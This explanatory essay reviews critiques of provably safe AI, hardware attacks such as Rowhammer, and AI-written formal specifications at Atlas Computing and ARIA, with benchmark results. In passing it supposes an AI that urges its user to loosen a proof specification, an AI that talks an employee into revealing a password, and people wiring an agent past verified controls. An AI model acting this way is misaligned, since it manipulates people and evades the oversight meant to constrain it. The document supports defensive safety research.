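Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is one such task. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so there is no specification for a proof to check the program against. Omohundro's "simple network" might recognise pedestrians, but then someone would have to verify its weights. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, another critic predicted that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a huge effort to improve verification.

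Tegmark answers with a conjecture that a more intelligent AI could turn more of what it knows into code than people can. He bases this on the fact that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code. His conjecture seems plausible for planning a route or controlling a rocket, where the knowledge can be written as rules. It is less convincing for perception, because a more intelligent programmer would still need a definition of a pedestrian. Developers who skipped the proofs would keep an advantage on perception tasks.

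Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a harmless tool won't stay a tool for long, because somebody will turn it into an agent with a trivial loop. They will ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, carry out the commands, report the result and ask again.

Proofs can deal with part of this problem. A program verified to pay at most $1,000 at a time can still pay out $1 million if a loop runs it a thousand times. A better specification would include the running total T and allow a payment of d dollars only if T + d ≤ L, where L is the overall limit. The total starts at zero and no permitted payment can take it above L, so it stays within the limit however long the loop runs.

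The protection works only if every payment goes through the verified program, and Hatfield-Dodds worries about people connecting the AI directly to the robot or the bank account. Tegmark and Omohundro would stop them with hardware that runs only certified programs. That could work, but only if nearly all powerful hardware had the restriction, and achieving that is as much a political problem as a technical one.

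Advice and persuasion are harder still, because the output is not a program. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and the developer can't know whether a user will put an answer in a private email or a political speech. An AI could even deliver a valid proof along with a message urging its user to loosen the specification next time, and the checker would examine only the proof.

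For outputs like these, researchers can measure risk by sampling. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, let a classifier or a human decide which answers are harmful, since nobody can list every harmful answer. If none of 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt is harmful, a standard formula gives 99 percent confidence that the chance of harm is below 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or about 0.5 percent. That limit applies only to that prompt, and an attacker can try others. Nazeri and colleagues' own method searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The total is a proven minimum for the chance of harm, so the method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

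### What a correct program can resist

Verified code has a clearer benefit when an AI is attacking it. A proof of functional correctness shows that a program does what its specification requires on every input. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of attack that are not listed in the specification.

Suppose an online service adds positive numbers, and a proof shows that it only ever outputs positive numbers. If an attacker could send it a message that made it run any code they liked, they could make it output zero, which the proof rules out. So no such message exists, even one that uses a trick nobody has invented yet. This is a large gain for defenders, who usually have to anticipate every kind of attack because an attacker needs only one that works.

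The weak specification would still permit an attack that made the service return the wrong positive number. Full functional correctness would rule out that attack too, because it requires the right sum. Neither specification covers how long the calculation takes, so the service might still reveal secret data through its timing. However secure the service is, an AI could phone an employee and persuade them to hand over a password.

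### Attacks below the program

A proof about software assumes that the hardware works as described. Omohundro himself points to Rowhammer, an attack on the memory chips in most computers. An attacker who repeatedly reads certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows and use the changes to extract cryptographic keys. The proof remains valid, but it assumes that stored data changes only when the program changes it, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. Denser chips are more vulnerable, and attackers have found ways round the fixes so far.

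Omohundro would extend the proof to cover the memory hardware. Engineers would model the memory's electrical behaviour, work out every dangerous access pattern, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce one. That might well stop Rowhammer, but the new proof would depend on the electrical model, and an attacker could look for something the model leaves out. Each layer added to the proof makes an attack harder but not impossible.

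### Which machine the proof describes

Dickson's fifth objection would apply even if every layer had a correct proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to help parties who don't trust each other, since anyone can check them. Dickson replies that checking a proof doesn't show that it describes the actual machine. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and finding out could mean taking it apart down to its smallest components. Users of an online service can't inspect the machine at all, so they can't tell whether it is running the program covered by the proof. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

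Omohundro's reply is the tamper-sensing hardware he proposed for DNA synthesis machines, which he and Tegmark call "provable contracts". It resembles the Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's devices that protects cryptographic keys, but it would come with a proof that any tampering erases the keys. The chip could sign a statement identifying the program it is running, and a remote user could check the signature. If someone opened the chip, it could no longer sign. Omohundro also wants trustworthy records of each component's manufacture and maintenance.

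This would greatly reduce the need for inspection, because an inspector could examine a chip at the factory and rely on its sensors afterwards. Somebody would still have to check that the factory built the chip described in the proof and kept no copy of its keys. The claim that the sensors detect every kind of interference is also a claim about the physical world. A commenter on Dickson's essay noted that today's secure enclaves have no such proof and are probably good enough only because few people face a determined attacker.

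### What carries over to Atlas

These critics do not discuss Atlas's design, but the objection about weights doesn't apply to it, because Atlas planned to check an AI's outputs, not the AI itself.

The objection about learned skills hardly affects Atlas's main project either, because operating systems and databases are already explicit software, and a verified version doesn't have to compete with a neural network. The objection does affect the broader ambition of making AI prove that it obeys rules, because much of what people want from AI is advice, conversation or perception, and nobody can write a full specification for those.

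The problems with hardware would also affect Atlas's software tools. A company that checks a proof, compiles the program itself and runs it on its own computers has good reason to believe that the proof describes what it is running, though a Rowhammer attack could still break that guarantee. A customer who uses the same program over the internet has to trust the company. Atlas's two founding projects did not include tamper-sensing chips, so someone else would have to build them.

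## Whether AI can write specifications people can trust

In his fourth objection, Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will help much with modelling the world and specifying what is safe until it is too late. He argues that human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and proof systems, and that an AGI is by definition about as capable as a human expert. Adding many more experts might not change much, so he expects major help to come only from superintelligence, if at all. Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree, conceding that an AI may have to reach AGI level before it can turn everything it knows into code.

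Omohundro was more hopeful in his 2024 reply. He reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and believed many safety applications would quickly follow.

### Proofs became cheap first

The forecast about theorem proving was right, and probably too cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes a Lean version of the proof, finished a day later. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted, in the same month, a hypothesis about how hard logic problems are, which many results in computer science depended on. That refutation also came with a Lean proof.

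These results weaken Dickson's argument that AI will also fail to solve problems that experts have failed to solve for decades. However, mathematicians had already stated both problems precisely, and a checker could reject any invalid proof, whereas nobody has a checker that compares a specification with what people want.

The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years of work, which shows how much effort easier proofs could save. The work was worthwhile, since *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team.

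*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on which Miyazono gave feedback, combines the few available measurements. They suggest that a specification's length grows roughly in proportion to the code's, while the proof effort grows with the square of the code's length. Linux has about 4,000 times as many lines as seL4. Even if engineers could now repeat the seL4 proof in eight person-years, as its authors estimate, a proof for Linux would by that scaling take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million, person-years.

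That figure is very rough because it extrapolates from a single project, but it helps explain why making proofs easier shifts the difficulty to the specification. If AI wrote the proofs with almost no human effort, most of the 128 million person-years of work would be unnecessary, but somebody would still have to write and check a specification about 4,000 times as long as seL4's. In ARIA's revised thesis, Ammann similarly expects that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

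### What "sorted" leaves out

Suppose someone asks an AI for a verified program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A program that always returns [0, 0, 0] meets it too.

The usual fix for a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order is to also require that it be a rearrangement of the input. For plain numbers, only one output for each input meets both conditions. The sorting theorem in CSLib, a library of computer science written in Lean, includes both.

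A specification that only requires correct sorting still allows a program that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers. CSLib therefore has a second theorem, which states that its sorting program makes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons for a list of n items. The programmer marks by hand which steps count, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a user could get the marks wrong. If someone forgot a mark, the theorem would still be valid, because it counts only marked steps, but the program could make more comparisons than the limit.

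Now suppose the list contains bank transactions and the program sorts them by date. The specification doesn't require transactions from the same day to stay in their original order. A deposit and a withdrawal could swap places, and the bank might charge the customer for an overdraft that never happened. Someone who knows about banking would have to notice this, because the proof would succeed whether or not the program kept the original order.

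Specialists also miss specification errors. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

### The tool Atlas planned

Atlas expected this difficulty, and its founding plan included software to help people write and inspect specifications. A 2024 talk, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, outlined its roadmap with the Topos Institute. The roadmap's thesis was that formal verification is the best protection for society's systems against attacks by people or AI, and that AI could make it widespread enough to favour defenders. The talk also presented building a program to be correct by construction as better than having a language model write it token by token. In 2025 Miyazono argued that specialists in formal verification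 are scarce and that AI could soon make up for the shortage.

The Schmidt Sciences grant was for a tool to do the specification part of this plan. For the sorting program, the tool would presumably turn a plain-language request into a formal statement, show the user that the statement allows an empty list, and check the corrected version against examples with known answers.

In March 2025 Miyazono told supporters that the first target would be cryptography described in ordinary language. This was a sensible place to start, because cryptographic standards are already fairly exact and mistakes in cryptography are expensive. He hoped to apply the same framework to other kinds of policy later. Atlas hired Jason Gross, lead author of the compact proofs about tiny transformers, for the ten months of the grant.

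Atlas does not appear to have released a finished tool or published a test of one. Miyazono promised demonstrations on Atlas's blog and GitHub page, but did not mention the tool in his updates to supporters in November 2025 and February 2026. The best evidence on whether the tool could work therefore comes from other groups.

### How often AI captures the intent

The success rates for verified programs ("vericoding") that Tegmark reported in 2025 come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The 82 percent for Dafny counts every task that at least one of nine models solved. The best single model solved 67.5 percent.

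Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of the successes by hand. In about 9 percent, the specification was too weak, and in another 15 percent, AI had translated it badly from another source. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had correctly proved something other than what people originally wanted.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well AI agents write specifications. The researchers gave agents 581 programming-contest problems in ordinary language and asked for formal specifications in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. They then turned each specification into a program that could accept or reject concrete cases. A good specification had to accept valid inputs and correct answers, and reject invalid inputs and wrong answers.

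In one example, the task is to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 would wrongly accept 3. Contestants had designed some of the test cases to break one another's programs, and these cases exposed errors that the official tests missed.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 77.8 percent of the problems, while the other leading models passed 51 to 58 percent. The agents often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code. Agarwal and colleagues also had a language model judge the specifications, and it missed 26 percent of the failures that their tests caught. A company that let one AI approve another's specification to save time would therefore miss many errors.

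Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, where the best model of late 2025 succeeded on 28 percent of 164 small problems. But a specification passed only if a model could also prove, in the proof assistant Rocq, that it accepted every correct answer in the tests. Even with specifications written by human experts, the best model could complete those proofs for only 30 percent of the problems. The low score therefore probably reflects weak proving much more than weak specifications.

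### When the program is already wrong

All of these tests start from a clear statement of the problem. People who want to verify old software also have the existing code, and an AI may copy any mistakes in it into the specification.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that counts the cells in a diamond shape. The requirement defines each diamond as the previous one plus all the cells that touch its sides. The program uses the correct formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier immediately accepted it. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it wrote a specification based on the step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not complete the proof.

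The specification that failed was closer to what people had asked for. If the programmer had left out the "+ 1", a specification copied from the code would have left it out too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues gave three models 903 incorrect C programs together with the original requirements, without telling the models that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject such a program. GPT-5.5 produced these results:

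| GPT-5.5's specification | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the requirement, so the verifier rejected the program | 235 | 26% |
| Did not match the requirement, but the verifier still rejected the program | 156 | 17% |
| Followed the program's mistake, so the verifier accepted it | 27 | 3% |
| Was too weak to expose the mistake, so the verifier accepted it | 6 | 1% |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 34% |
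| Was not valid in the specification language | 176 | 19% |

With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted a wrong program in 33 cases, or about 4 percent, compared with 8 and 9 percent for the other two models. But it also rejected most correct programs. Given the same kind of information about 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5 wrote specifications that led to a successful proof for only 25 percent, so a rejection was weak evidence of a bug.

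These figures probably understate what AI can do, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify some specifications that may have been good. The results of letting the models revise are more worrying. With feedback from the verifier, GPT-5.5 raised its successes on correct programs from 110 to 166, but its faithful specifications for incorrect programs fell from 256 to 251. A failed proof can mean that the program or the specification is wrong, and the model could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

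### Testing a specification before proving anything

Testing is an easier way to find weak specifications. Property-based testing, which Hatfield-Dodds's Hypothesis library performs for ordinary software, generates many inputs and checks whether a general property holds. It could quickly show that the first sorting specification allows an empty list as a correct answer for [3, 1, 2].

Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey used property-based testing to check specifications in Lean, and described the results in May 2026 in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, on the blog Proofs and Intuitions. Their method flagged about 10 percent of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. Evidently a specification can be flawed even when a person wrote it, and some studies that score AI against these benchmarks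 may be comparing its work with flawed specifications.

Property-based tests can also be a source of specifications, since each one states something a programmer wants to be true. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,039 such tests from real Python projects and used AI to translate a quarter of them into Lean. Galois, a formal methods company, says ARIA funded the work.

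Incomplete specifications can be useful too. In an experiment described in *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), older language models wrote conditions that a program's output should meet, and these conditions caught one in eight real bugs in large Java projects. That is useful for debugging, but it falls far short of a guarantee.

Testing works best when someone can recognise a wrong answer. It would expose the empty list at once, but would catch the swapped bank transactions only if someone had decided that their order mattered.

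### Cryptography and WireGuard

Cryptography avoids part of this problem because published standards already define what the code should do. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (July 2026) describes a division of labour similar to the one Atlas wanted. AI agents write the proofs and intermediate steps, while people concentrate on reviewing the formal versions of the standards and the main properties. Microsoft has published specifications and proofs for parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library it uses in Windows. This is good evidence that Atlas chose a feasible first target, but most software has no comparable standard.

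Galois' *High Voltage* page describes an attempt by Galois and the company Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections that is part of Linux. This code handles the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. Galois is using established tools in Rocq, and Math, Inc. is attempting the same task in Lean. RAND, the research organisation that conceived and funded the project, wants to know whether AI can reduce years of work to days or weeks.

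Neither company appears to have published a result yet. If they fail, they plan to document what stopped them. A success would be stronger evidence about how much work proofs take than about AI's ability to write specifications, because WireGuard's designers have already specified the protocol.

### Changes of course at ARIA and Atlas

ARIA's original programme aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The May 2026 thesis moves money into verification tools and also changes that aim. ARIA has turned to making society more resilient because Ammann now doubts that such agreement will come in time.

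The programme puts cybersecurity first because AI is making attacks easier and because projects such as the seL4 drone have shown that verified components can withstand them. It also funds ways for people to examine specifications, including tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Atlas proposed much the same thing in 2024.

Atlas worked for a time on secure hardware for AI chips, the kind of hardware that Omohundro's proposals need, and spun that work out in early 2025 as a company called Earendil. In November 2025 Miyazono announced a new strategy for Atlas, which was to make it easier for specialists to tackle neglected problems related to powerful AI, and published a list of organisations that someone could found.

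By February 2026 Miyazono was recruiting "field strategists" and raising money to build organisations that would work towards "AI resilience". He said many grantmakers complain that too few organisations have the skills and contacts to solve the most important problems. Atlas would start from a problem, design a solution and then find people to carry it out. Its list of problems covered biosecurity and the theft of AI models, and it had a separate list of about 20 cybersecurity challenges.

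Neither Miyazono nor Ammann attributes these changes to the critics of provable safety. Ammann does list as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system actually in use, which resembles Dickson's fifth objection. Miyazono gives no reason for moving away from specification tools, so the move does not show that the tool had failed.

Atlas also kept some of its work on formal verification. Its researcher Alexandre Rademaker is technical lead of CSLib and co-wrote the paper about it. Barrett and colleagues want CSLib to do for computer science what Mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, does for mathematics. A programmer could then use a shared definition of "sorted" that many people had already checked. They also plan to translate code from languages such as Rust and C++ into a simpler language inside Lean, where people or AI could prove things about it. In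 February 2026 Rademaker had just launched a project to formalise Amazon's library for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptographic software relies on.
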